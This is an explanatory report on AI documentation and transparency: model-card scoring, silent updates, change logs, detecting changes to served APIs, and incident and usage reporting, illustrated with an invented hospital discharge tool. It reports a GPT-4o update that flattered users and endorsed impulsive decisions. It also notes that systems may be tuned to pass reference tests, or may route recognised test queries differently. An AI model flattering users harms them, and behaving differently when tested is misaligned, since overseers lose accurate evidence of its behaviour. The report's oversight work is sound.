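Programs can also grade the cards that developers publish. Mamirov and colleagues use a program that searches the web for a model's public documents for each item on a checklist. Three language models then label the information as detailed, mentioned or absent, and the majority label is used. Safety evaluations count for 25% of the total score and critical risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, for 20%. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3.

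At that price, a regulator could rescore every major model each week. But Mamirov and colleagues report no comparison with human graders, so the error rate is unknown, and three language models may well make the same mistake. A developer can also score high without having published a good card. In December 2025, xAI was among the top scorers at about 80%, eight months before it published its first extensive card. The program gives credit for information on any public page, but a deployer has to find those pages first.

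Developers might also write documentation just to raise their score. Mamirov and colleagues acknowledge this risk but argue that vague statements score lower than specific ones, and that comparisons with competitors and over time would expose selective disclosure. This should discourage empty safety sections, but it does little about specific statements that are wrong or out of date. The hospital's 2% omission rate would count as "detailed" at launch, and would still do so after the host's update made it wrong.

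## Keeping the documentation true of the system being served

The hospital group's card gives a 2% omission rate for model version 4.1 with instruction set 7. That rate can change even if the model version and instruction set stay the same, because many other things affect the draft that reaches the doctor's screen.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the possible changes into three layers. At the model layer, a company can retrain the weights, swap in a smaller model trained to imitate the original, or compress the model by storing its weights less precisely. The system layer includes the system prompt, the safety filters, the tools the model may call, the component that retrieves documents for it, the routing that decides which server or model answers a request, and the computation allotted to each answer. The surface layer covers differences between a company's chatbot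 and its API, the interface that other firms' software uses. A change at any layer is a silent update if it materially affects users and nobody publicly discloses it.

Deployers can make silent updates too, for example if the informatics team changes how the tool selects notes and doesn't tell the doctors.

### Faults that companies explained afterwards

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI moved ChatGPT to a new version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that had each looked like an improvement, including a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's automated tests looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no launch test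 measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released it. By Sunday 27 April the problem was obvious. Staff edited the system prompt that night as a stopgap, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future and to list their known limitations. The episode is a good argument against letting developers disclose only the changes they expect to matter.

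Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes bugs in the servers and software that run its Claude models, rather than in the models' weights. One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of requests when it began on 5 August, and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, after a routine change in how the company spread its traffic made it worse. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes made the software discard the most likely next word.

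Pinning a fixed version of the model would not have protected a customer from any of these. Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and the company's privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The damage also varied by host. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, so a useful notice has to name the affected hosts as well as the model.

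Even one line of instructions can make a model perform worse. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company added a line to the system prompt of its programming tool on 16 April 2026, telling the model to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task required more. Weeks of internal testing had found no problems, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line after four days. It has promised to run a broad suite of tests for every future change to that prompt. The hospital's own instruction to keep summaries short is similar and deserves the same broad testing.

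### Aliases and snapshots in practice

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, with its own identifier. Snapshots and aliases are hard to tell apart by name. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot, because Anthropic stopped putting dates in its identifiers starting with that generation. Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind an identifier, but warns that changes to the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model can occasionally affect behaviour.

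OpenAI describes snapshots as a way to lock in a version, but the page for its chat-latest alias lists only chat-latest as a snapshot. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the company moved this alias in June, August and October 2026, but it doesn't list a dated snapshot that a customer could go back to. OpenAI does recommend other models for production use.

Google gives two weeks' notice by email before moving a "latest" alias. It advises most production apps to use a specific stable model, because stable models "usually don't change". On 8 October 2026, however, Google began routing requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The older model had been generally available for eight weeks. A hospital that had chosen it based on its August model card, and had avoided aliases, would have been using a different model from that day. Google listed the change in its public changelog, but software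 requesting the old name would have kept getting answers instead of an error message, which would have made the change much easier to miss.

Pinning a snapshot is still worthwhile where a host offers it. The host will eventually retire the snapshot, so pinning mostly gives the hospital time to test the next version before doctors depend on it.

### What nine developers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall studied whether outsiders can follow these changes. They scored nine developers on 29 questions about version names, changelogs, chatbots, the retirement of old models, safety evaluations, reproducibility and support for monitoring. They scored seven hosts on four separate questions. They collected more than 270 pieces of evidence from public documents, terms of service and ordinary API access.

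The developers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. Cohere scored 22, but the two questions about chatbots didn't apply to it, so it earned a slightly larger share of its possible points (62.9%) than OpenAI did (62.2%).

| What an outsider can find | Developers |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| A public changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
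| A documented way to pin a fixed version | 5 of 9 |
| Descriptions of behaviour changes in existing models | 3 of 9 |
| A list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact version tested | 1 of 9 |
| The snapshot behind the company's chatbot | 0 of 7 |
| A way to trace an API answer to the evaluation of the version that gave it | 0 of 9 |

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports safety results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but customers call dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the card doesn't identify which snapshot OpenAI tested. Anthropic came closest to connecting its test results to the model it released, since it names a fixed version and reports that it evaluated the final released snapshot. However, some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest across several internal versions, including versions without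 safeguards. Even with Anthropic, outsiders have to trust the company that the model it serves today is the one it tested.

The individual answers are more informative than the totals. A long notice period before a model is retired can earn three points, while a link from the API to the evaluation can earn only one. Six of the seven hosts scored three out of four, although only Together AI disclosed how much it compresses each model. Meta's low score may partly reflect restricted access to its API during the study.

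One person did all the scoring, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score. Nobody else scored the developers independently, so it isn't known how often two raters would agree. The paper is inconsistent about behaviour changes, giving four developers in one sentence and three in the scores. The zeros are probably more reliable than the other scores, because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples to each one. However, they looked only at public information. A developer may keep excellent internal records or share more with customers under contract, and they caution that a low score is not evidence of misconduct.

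The missing link between documentation and the version being served is technically feasible, at least in some settings. The host Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator who records the hash can return to the same version later.

### Change logs and triggers for re-testing

Much of the remedy is record-keeping. The developer names the tested snapshot in the card and publishes a list of which snapshot each alias points to and the date of each change. The host documents its compression settings and filters. Both then record every change, with its date, in a change log, at any layer, even if the version number stays the same.

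On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images. The model names stayed the same, but OpenAI listed both models in its changelog, described the tasks that would improve, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. A deployer can act on this notice, though knowing the size of the effect would help.

The hospital needs a log of its own that covers its suppliers' changes as well as its own. An invented entry might read:

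> 14 June, 09:00. The host began serving model version 4.1 in a more compressed form. We kept instruction set 7 and the same note-selection rule. We reran the 500 launch cases on 15 June and found 13 omissions, compared with 10 in March. Doctors should continue to check every record over 20 pages. The host can restore the earlier form until 14 July.

Someone also has to decide which changes require new tests, and the legal definition of a substantial modification leaves much of that judgement to the provider. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, each with its own response. This report adds the hospital examples in the table.

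| Trigger | What sets it off | Proposed response | For the discharge tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift on benchmarks or in what the model refuses, or a new dangerous ability | A full re-evaluation | Omissions reach 4% on the fixed cases, so the team repeats its launch tests |
| Behaviour drift | Answers to a large fixed set of prompts move further than a set limit | An update to the documentation | Drafts of the same records become a fifth shorter, so doctors review a sample and the team corrects the card |
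| Component change | Someone alters a prompt, filter, tool, routing rule or other part | A log entry within a fixed period | The team changes how the tool selects notes, logs it that day and reruns the long records |

The component trigger is the most useful of the three for a hospital because it is the only one that works before anyone measures a difference. But a log entry alone is a weak response. The line in Claude Code's prompt passed weeks of testing and still did harm, so the hospital should rerun at least its difficult cases after every component change.

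Abraham and Bucknall offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations. They also expect some companies to tune their systems to the reference tests and let behaviour drift where the tests don't cover it. Rotating the tests, or giving trusted outsiders private tests, would make this harder but wouldn't prevent it.

### Detecting a change from outside

The hospital can't log a change its host never mentions, but it can look for signs of one. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and some APIs return the highest of these probabilities along with the answer. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to APIs every hour and recorded the logarithms of the returned probabilities.

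These numbers fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the method compares averages from two batches of requests. A program shuffles the numbers between the batches many times and counts how often shuffling alone produces a gap as large as the original one. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of extra training. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods.

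The researchers monitored 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one company) for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. The average was about 0.86 per endpoint per year, or roughly one every 14 months, though the rate varied a lot between companies. They found none at OpenAI. All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, whose users might reasonably have expected stability. When the team asked companies about some earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, and xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply.

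Only 23% of the endpoints that the team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the necessary probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only the text of the answer. It searches for prompts on which two tokens share the highest score. The temperature setting, T, controls how random the model's choice of token is. If the scores of two tokens differ by d, the model picks the higher-scoring one e^(d/T) times as often as the other. In a tie, d is zero, so each token appears about half the time.

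If an update moves the scores slightly apart, so that d is 0.05, the split at a temperature of 1 becomes roughly 51 to 49, which nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.01, the leading token appears 99.3% of the time, so a handful of requests is enough to see the change.

The team used this method on 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of them, a redirection from one Mistral model to an entirely different one, but nobody has confirmed the rest.

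Both methods may become less useful. OpenAI doesn't let customers of GPT-6 Astra set the temperature or see log probabilities, and Google deprecated its temperature setting in July 2026. A dishonest host could also evade detection by recognising specially constructed test queries and sending only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns of this in the case of hosts that secretly substitute a compressed copy of an open-weight model. Old discharge records are harder to recognise as tests because they look just like the hospital's ordinary traffic.

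Contracts can also hinder monitoring. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers have terms that forbid benchmarking or could discourage it. Cohere, which did well on disclosure, explicitly prohibits it. The hospital should get written permission for its own monitoring before it signs.

### Testing whether omissions have really doubled

An alarm from one of these methods shows that something changed, but patients may be no worse off. Suppose the hospital group gets such an alarm and the host has announced nothing. Doctors had reviewed 1,000 summaries before that date and found omissions in 20. They review 1,000 fresh ones and find omissions in 40. (These figures are invented too.)

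If the true rate were the same in both periods, the best estimate of it would be 60 in 2,000, or 3%. The standard two-proportion test divides the observed difference by the amount of variation that chance would typically produce at that rate:

z = (0.04 − 0.02) / √(0.03 × 0.97 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 2.6

Chance alone would produce a gap this large, in either direction, in a little under 1% of such comparisons, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The size of the increase is much less certain and could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points.

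Smaller samples would have left the matter open. With 4 omissions in 200 summaries before and 8 in 200 after, the rates are the same as in the larger samples, but z is only 1.2, and chance would produce such a gap about a quarter of the time. But reviewing 1,000 drafts at 15 minutes each takes 250 hours, which no hospital will want to do every month. The alarm takes little work to run and helps the group decide when to do the full review. It also sets the comparison date in advance, so the team can't pick the split that looks worst.

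The test doesn't identify the cause. The second 1,000 patients may have had longer records, or the reviewers may have become stricter. To check, the team can run the first 1,000 records through the current system and ask doctors to grade the old and new drafts without telling them which is which. If the new drafts omit more, neither explanation accounts for the difference. The team can then check its own log for changes to the instructions or the note selection and, if it finds none, report the result to the host.

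The group shouldn't wait for the answer before acting. Its rule was to use a new version only while omissions stayed below 4%, and 40 in 1,000 is exactly 4%. It should go back to the earlier version if the host still offers it, and otherwise have doctors check every draft against the medication chart.

### What to publish and what to share privately

Companies have some good reasons not to publish every detail. Attackers can use an exact account of a repaired filter to learn what used to get through, and perhaps what still gets through at hosts that haven't installed the repair.

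Disclosure rules could also slow down repairs if they require evaluation or approval before a change. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt within hours of recognising the sycophancy problem, and a duty to re-evaluate the system first would have left users with the flattering model for longer. The objection is much weaker for a log entry made a day or two after the change, which is closer to what the component trigger requires.

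The volume of changes is a harder problem, because the few important entries in a log would be hard to find among hundreds of minor ones. Nebius AI told the researchers who asked about suspected changes that it makes changes regularly. Hosts could state in each entry which models are affected and whether customers should rerun their tests, so that the hospital's software can pick out the relevant entries.

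A deployer doesn't need most of the sensitive details. It needs to know that something changed, when and at which layer, which products and hosts were affected, what effect to expect, and how to revert. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a researcher asked for a dated snapshot of the ChatGPT model so that others could reproduce published results, and added that nobody needed to see its contents. A host could also attach a hash of its settings to every answer, so that customers could tell when the settings changed without learning what they were.

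The exact prompts, thresholds and test results can go to a regulator or to an auditor bound by confidentiality, and large customers can negotiate for more. But a small clinic has little bargaining power, and patients and independent researchers have no contract, so the fact and date of each change should be public even when the explanation is private. For a security repair, the explanation can come after every host has installed the repair, which can take time. Anthropic, for example, fixed its routing bug on 4 September 2025, finished the rollout to its own platforms and Google's by 16 September, and was still working on Amazon's when it published its account.

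## Reporting usage, monitoring results and incidents

The hospital group can learn from a change log what its suppliers altered, but not what happened to patients afterwards. Suppose dozens of other hospitals have built discharge tools on the same model, and a few notice missing medicines a month before the group does. The group and the developer would both want to know, and the developer may not have heard about it either.

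Developers can publish five main kinds of information about a model in use.

| Information | Who could act on it | How to protect users | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage by purpose, sector and region | Regulators choosing what to inspect, developers choosing what to test | Publish totals and leave out small groups | The developer counts only the traffic it can see |
| Performance on live traffic | Deployers setting checks and staffing | Have a few trained reviewers grade a sample, and publish only the rates | Reviewers rarely look at outputs that raised no alarm |
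| Policy violations and enforcement | Security teams, other developers, police | Describe methods and totals, and leave out bystanders and victims | Counts rise when detection improves |
| Incidents and fixes | Deployers who may have the same fault | Remove names and case details | Famous products attract more reports |
| Findings on social impact | Legislators, employers, unions | Use surveys and public statistics where possible | Other causes move the same numbers |

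### How much developers disclose

Most developers publish very little about usage, monitoring results or incidents. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models (large models that others build on) on 100 indicators worth one point each. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored highest, with 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. The developers disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models, and what effects the models have.

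Some of the usage indicators are demanding, such as the number of monthly users of the developer's five main products, usage by country, the five largest government contracts, and an anonymised, representative dataset of queries sorted by purpose.

Seven indicators concern monitoring. A developer gets credit for a bug bounty (payments to outsiders who find vulnerabilities) that covers the model, a clear process for outsiders to report flaws, and a "safe harbor" policy on whether it would take legal action against people who test the model in good faith. It also gets credit for disclosing major security incidents, misuse, and how it coordinates with governments after release. The seventh indicator requires a way for users to give feedback and a summary of the main kinds received. A developer could earn all seven points without publishing any error rates. For the hospital, a high score means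 somebody will probably answer when it reports a problem, which is useful to know before it signs a contract.

The average score fell 17 points from 58 in 2024, but much of the fall comes from changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) uses rewritten indicators, several of them stricter, and includes four companies scored for the first time. Those four averaged 21.5. Without them the 2025 average would be about 49, so they account for roughly half of the drop. Five companies from the 2024 edition also left the index. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, and companies that write their own reports tend to score higher.

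Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but no longer does. In July 2026, the project's website still presented this edition as its latest.

Companies that sell mainly to other businesses took the top three places, possibly because business customers can ask for documents before they sign. Five of the biggest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little to gain from a high one.

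### Counting uses without reading conversations

A developer can have software label each conversation with a purpose and a sector, discard the text, and publish only the totals for groups above a minimum size. These totals can still expose people. If a report gives the national figure for questions about a rare disease and the figures for every region but one, anyone can find the missing figure by subtraction. The developer therefore has to check which withheld figures a reader could work out from the published ones.

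Few developers publish such totals. *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a report by Pratt and Tanjaya for the non-profit Partnership on AI, found little evidence that developers of open or closed models share usage data. It highlights Anthropic's usage research as an early example to build on. Outsiders have filled part of the gap with surveys, investigative journalism and collections of chatbot conversations such as WildChat, but people who volunteer their conversations may not use chatbots as others do.

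Usage figures also depend on what the developer can see. The hospital group uses its model through a host, so the developer may count none of its discharge summaries. The developer sees even less of what people do with downloaded weights. A report that put healthcare at 3% of conversations could therefore be accurate for the developer's own chatbot but badly wrong for all use of the model. Pratt and Tanjaya suggest that the companies running applications collect usage data and that developers combine it.

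Usage figures also depend on whether a report counts requests or people. If it counts requests, an automated tool that sends 1,000 a day adds more to the total than 1,000 people who each ask one question a week. A regulator assessing where people might be harmed probably cares more about the number of people, while a developer planning its tests may care about both.

### Performance on live traffic: OpenAI's image classifier

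On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. Platforms already compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known images, but this method can't find new ones, so they also need a classifier to estimate whether an unfamiliar image shows abuse. The card has separate sections for an offline evaluation, an online evaluation, and tests by early partners.

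Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports an online evaluation on images that users had uploaded. OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. Each flag would therefore be about 1.9 times as likely to be correct (1 ÷ 0.52), and reviewers would look at about half as many images. This seems close to a measurement of live performance, but it is a forecast from real uploads, made in time for the launch. A live performance report would keep repeating the measurement while customers used the classifier.

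Real uploads are still much better evidence than a test set. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) notes that the card explains why precision, the share of flags that are correct, can be very different on real traffic. The main reason is that abuse is rare among ordinary uploads. ROOST makes free safety software and was a launch partner for the classifier.

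A hypothetical classifier catches 90% of abusive images and wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless ones. On a test set with 1,000 images of each kind, it correctly flags 900 images and wrongly flags one. Among a million ordinary uploads, of which 100 are abusive, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags about 1,000. Only about one flag in 12 is correct, even though the classifier's error rates are the same. A platform that used the test results to decide how many reviewers to hire would hire far too few.

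Live traffic has the opposite weakness, because reviewers can check every flagged image but not the millions that raised no flag, so the number of missed images stays unknown. Finding "roughly the same number" as the older tool doesn't show how many were missed, because both tools could be missing the same images. The hospital has the same problem if it counts only the omissions that doctors report. The remedy is for its monthly sample to include drafts that nobody complained about.

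The partners' results are harder to use. One company, fal, reported that its reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse images. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second isn't restricted to high-confidence flags and a ban depends on the platform's rules as well as on whether the classifier was right.

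In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children in the card's test set, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. If the test set resembles real cases, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected.

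A platform that knows this can lower the score at which the classifier flags an image, or send more borderline images to human reviewers. ROOST adds that OpenAI reports weaker results for the youngest children and hasn't tested the classifier on video. Camille François, one of Rodriguez's co-authors, works at ROOST, so the praise for the card isn't entirely independent. However, OpenAI itself reported the gap in detection rates, and the figure is more credible because it reflects badly on OpenAI's product.

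### Bans, violations and threat reports

Developers of closed models can watch for misuse and ban accounts. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company's team investigates suspicious activity, tries to identify who is behind it, bans the accounts involved, and uses what it learns to improve its safeguards. It then shares some of the findings with governments, other companies and the public.

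Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance and fraud. Anthropic hopes other developers will recognise similar patterns on their own platforms. Allison-Hope and Wallace add that such reports give policymakers real cases to discuss, such as a system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards in Mali.

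Criminals stole AI access keys (the passwords that software uses to reach a model) held by their victims' software vendors, and used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic suspects the criminals belong to the ShinyHunters group. The hospital's informatics team could respond by finding out which vendors hold its keys, replacing the keys regularly, and setting an alarm for requests that the discharge tool didn't send.

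The report is a poor guide to how common each kind of misuse is, because it covers what Anthropic describes as its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. In the PDF version that Anthropic published on 10 September, influence operations take up 40 pages and scams and fraud take up four, but this doesn't mean influence operations are ten times as common.

Anthropic also reports that only one of the cases involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. Those models' safeguards may explain this, but Fable 5 came out only in June, and Anthropic may not have detected all misuse.

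Enforcement totals are similarly hard to interpret. Anthropic banned 832 accounts between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking the cyber-related parts of its usage policy, and used an analysis of those accounts to update its detection tools. Outsiders can't tell whether that total reflects good enforcement or widespread abuse without knowing how many accounts misused the model undetected and how many bans were mistakes.

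Counting rules also affect the totals that companies report. In its child safety report for the first half of 2025, OpenAI says that it may send several reports about the same user or image to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US clearing house, and that follow-up reports count towards the total. ROOST expects reports across the industry to rise as more companies get better tools, even if abuse does not. A developer could prevent some misreadings by publishing the number of separate accounts, the number of successful appeals, and the date of any change in its detection methods.

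### Reports that travel up the chain

The law may require a developer to report an incident to a regulator, but deployers also need an account of what happened. Anthropic's 2025 postmortem of its routing bug is a good example. It gives dates and figures for each host, which a hospital that uses the model to write summaries could use to decide which weeks' summaries to recheck.

Developers often can't act on a problem until they hear about it, and the people who notice it are several steps away from them. Those people can use an incident database, which collects accounts of harm that has happened or nearly happened. The best known are the AI Incident Database, which Partnership on AI helped found, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. Both rely heavily on news coverage, so a chatbot that insults a celebrity is more likely to appear in them than an AI-written discharge summary that omits a blood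 thinner. Pratt and Tanjaya found little infrastructure for coordinated reporting by the companies themselves.

A flaw report describes a weakness, whether or not it has hurt anyone. Suppose the informatics team discovers that the model tends to drop a medicine when a later note cancels an earlier one. The team can write 20 fictional patient records that reproduce the fault and send them to the developer, who can test every current version on them without seeing any real patient's data. Software companies have handled security flaws this way for decades.

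Flaws like the hospital's fit this system less well, because bug bounties tend to reward finding security holes, and a dropped medicine isn't one. The team may also worry about whether its contract allows the testing. The safe harbor indicator in the transparency index matters because people who fear a lawsuit won't report what they find.

Reports from individuals become much more useful when somebody combines them. The hospital group discharges 2,000 patients a month, so when its omission rate rose from 2% to 6%, the number of faulty drafts rose from 40 to 120. If doctors correct nine out of ten of these, and patients or family doctors report one in ten of the rest, the group would receive about 14 reports a year instead of about five. Those reports would be spread over six hospitals, and the group might well attribute the increase to chance. If 50 similar groups sent their reports to one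 place, the total would rise from about 20 a month to about 60, and somebody would investigate.

Doctors and patients in the UK can report suspected side effects of drugs to the Yellow Card scheme, whose staff look for patterns that no single clinic could see. A similar scheme for AI models would need the date, the host, the model version, the task and the type of error, but not the patient's name. The model version would be the hardest to collect, because a family doctor reading an AI-written summary from a hospital has no way to know it. The hospital could end each summary with a short code that its team can match to the logs.

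Such reports show that a problem may exist but can't establish its rate, since nobody knows how many errors went unreported. They also surge after a news story, and one angry customer can file the same complaint many times. A cluster of reports should be followed by a proper sample, like the hospital's comparison of 1,000 summaries before and after a suspected change.

Most individual reports currently go only to the developer. Pratt and Tanjaya found that developers accept feedback through forms, email addresses and community forums but rarely publish summaries of it or explain what they did in response. It would be better for an independent body to hold the combined records, because the same model reaches people through many hosts and products, and a developer has little reason to publicise a rise in complaints about its own model.

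### Social impact and Partnership on AI's recommendations

Effects on society are the hardest to report because a developer can rarely trace them to one model. If hospitals in a region employ fewer medical secretaries after adopting discharge tools, the cause may be the tools or a cut to the region's health budget in the same year. Pratt and Tanjaya accept that direct attribution may be impossible and recommend tracking indicators instead, including effects on jobs, energy and water use, and how often people encounter labels on AI-generated content. Universities and civil society groups do most of this research. Developers can help by giving them data, money and access to models, although a company that picks which studies to fund can also bias the results.

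This is one of four practices that Pratt and Tanjaya recommend, along with sharing information on usage, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing users' feedback. They drew on more than 30 contributors from industry, universities and civil society, and collected over 70 examples of organisations that already follow some of these practices. They want companies to start publishing aggregated information now, while standards bodies work out common formats, and they ask governments to plan national functions for monitoring AI after deployment. They warn that without agreed responsibilities, companies can blame one another. For example, a developer can blame the host for a lack of usage data, and the host can blame its customers' contracts.

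In 2026, Partnership on AI published draft Disclosure Recommendations to help companies decide what to include about AI in their financial, sustainability and other public reports. Allison-Hope and Wallace explain the thinking behind them. (Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which is also one of Allison-Hope's clients.) Allison-Hope and Wallace borrow a test from financial reporting, under which information is material if leaving it out or misstating it could reasonably be expected to influence its main readers' decisions. They also want companies to report on a regular schedule, with the same categories and methods each year, so that readers can compare reports across years and companies.

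Whether information is material depends on the reader. The draft recommendations are for corporate reports, so a hospital shouldn't expect reports that follow them to include an omission rate. Keeping measures consistent can also leave them out of date. Wan and colleagues changed the Foundation Model Transparency Index's indicators to keep up with the industry, which made the 2024 and 2025 scores hard to compare.

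### Privacy, liability and trade secrets

Privacy is a good reason to keep conversations out of a public report but a weak reason to withhold totals and error rates. But some research needs the conversations themselves. Pratt and Tanjaya suggest giving academics controlled access and building tools that let users consent to sharing their data.

Fear of lawsuits is harder to answer. OpenAI has published a detection rate of 61.3% for one group of children, and a lawyer could quote it in court. No other company has published a card for this kind of classifier, so lawyers have no comparable figure for its rivals. A careless buyer might choose a rival because it has no known gap. ROOST calls this a "tragedy of first movers", in which nobody wants to publish first because these classifiers are hard to evaluate and the law restricts what companies can do with the images. Rodriguez and colleagues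 reply, correctly, that hiding a risk doesn't make it go away, but this doesn't change the company's incentives.

Buyers can change suppliers' incentives to disclose to some extent. ROOST's review software, Coop, shows a model card for every outside classifier it supports, even if all the fields are empty. A hospital could similarly ask each supplier for its omission rate on long records and count a missing answer against the supplier. A legal duty on all suppliers to publish the same figures would go further, since no company would then suffer for being the only honest one.

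Commercial secrecy justifies withholding less information than companies tend to claim. A list of a developer's largest customers would help its competitors, and so might a detailed breakdown of usage by sector. But an error rate or the date of an incident reveals almost nothing about how the developer built the model. IBM scored 95 out of 100 and disclosed six items that no other company did, so it evidently judged the drawbacks acceptable. A company that sells chatbots to the public might face greater drawbacks or see less benefit.

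Security sometimes justifies a delay in publishing incidents. Anthropic passed intelligence to authorities and industry partners where it thought this appropriate, and published its cases in September, when the oldest were about nine months old. That is soon enough for policymakers, but a hospital whose access key has been stolen needs a phone call the same day, so its contract should require the host and the developer to make one.

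## How to test whether a transparency tool improves risk management

The hospital group could receive every document described so far and still miss the same medicines. Finding out whether a card or notice helps requires comparing what people do with and without it, and few researchers have done so. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) reviewed 37 publications on 27 tools, six of which were for documentation. Most evaluations looked at usability, or how easily people can use a tool. Only four publications directly discussed effectiveness, or how far using a tool causes the change its designers want.

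In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about methods for evaluating AI systems. They tested their own method on two systems and interviewed six experts, and they call for larger and longer studies.

### Choosing a tool and a decision

A trial needs to involve a decision that the tool could change. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting test results, includes this question for readers in its interview guide: "When you look at evaluation results, what are you trying to decide?" Five tools are worth testing first because each is relevant to a decision that deployers already have to make.

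| Tool | Decision it should change | Outcome to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer card | Which checks to add before launch | Share of deployers who add the right check for a failure in the card |
| Card tied to a snapshot | Whether the published results apply to the version in use | Share who notice a mismatch and run their own tests |
| Change notice | Whether to retest, and how soon | Days from the change to a finished retest |
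| Live performance report | When to tighten checks or switch the tool off | Days from a rise in errors to a response, and the number of false alarms |
| Policy card | Whether the tool may act in a given case | Share of forbidden actions that go through, and of permitted ones that the card blocks |

Berman and colleagues recommend writing down a theory of change, which is a chain of if-then statements linking the tool to its goal. For a change notice, the chain might be that if the host emails the hospital before compressing the model, if the informatics team reads the email that week, and if the team then reruns its 500 cases, it will discover a rise in omissions before many patients are affected. Researchers can measure each step. Writing the steps down also helps them identify rival explanations, for example that the team might have rerun its cases anyway because a new manager wanted monthly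 tests.

Some improvements, such as naming the tested snapshot in the card, shouldn't wait for a trial. A trial would be useful for testing whether deployers notice when the named snapshot differs from the version they are using.

### Outcomes from weak to strong

Researchers can measure whether a document "works" in at least six ways. From the weakest evidence of better risk management to the strongest, they are:

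1. **Preference:** doctors like the new warning more than the old one.
2. **Reading time:** they finish it sooner.
3. **Comprehension:** they can explain which summaries need a check.
4. **Quality of a decision:** in a realistic exercise, they choose the right check.
5. **Safeguards adopted:** the hospital adds the check to its real tool and keeps it there.
6. **Incidents avoided:** fewer patients go home with a medicine missing from their summary.

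A good result at one level doesn't establish a good result at the next, which also depends on other things. Doctors may like a warning because of its layout, or finish it quickly because they skipped the important sentence. A team that chooses the right check in an exercise may have no budget for it at work.

People can even prefer explanations that help them less. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge the fat content of meals with advice from a simulated AI that was wrong a quarter of the time. Participants preferred and trusted one style of explanation but caught more of the AI's errors with the other. A different set of people, asked only to predict what the AI would decide, had the opposite preference. Predicting the AI's answer forces people to study the explanation, whereas someone making a real decision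 can ignore it.

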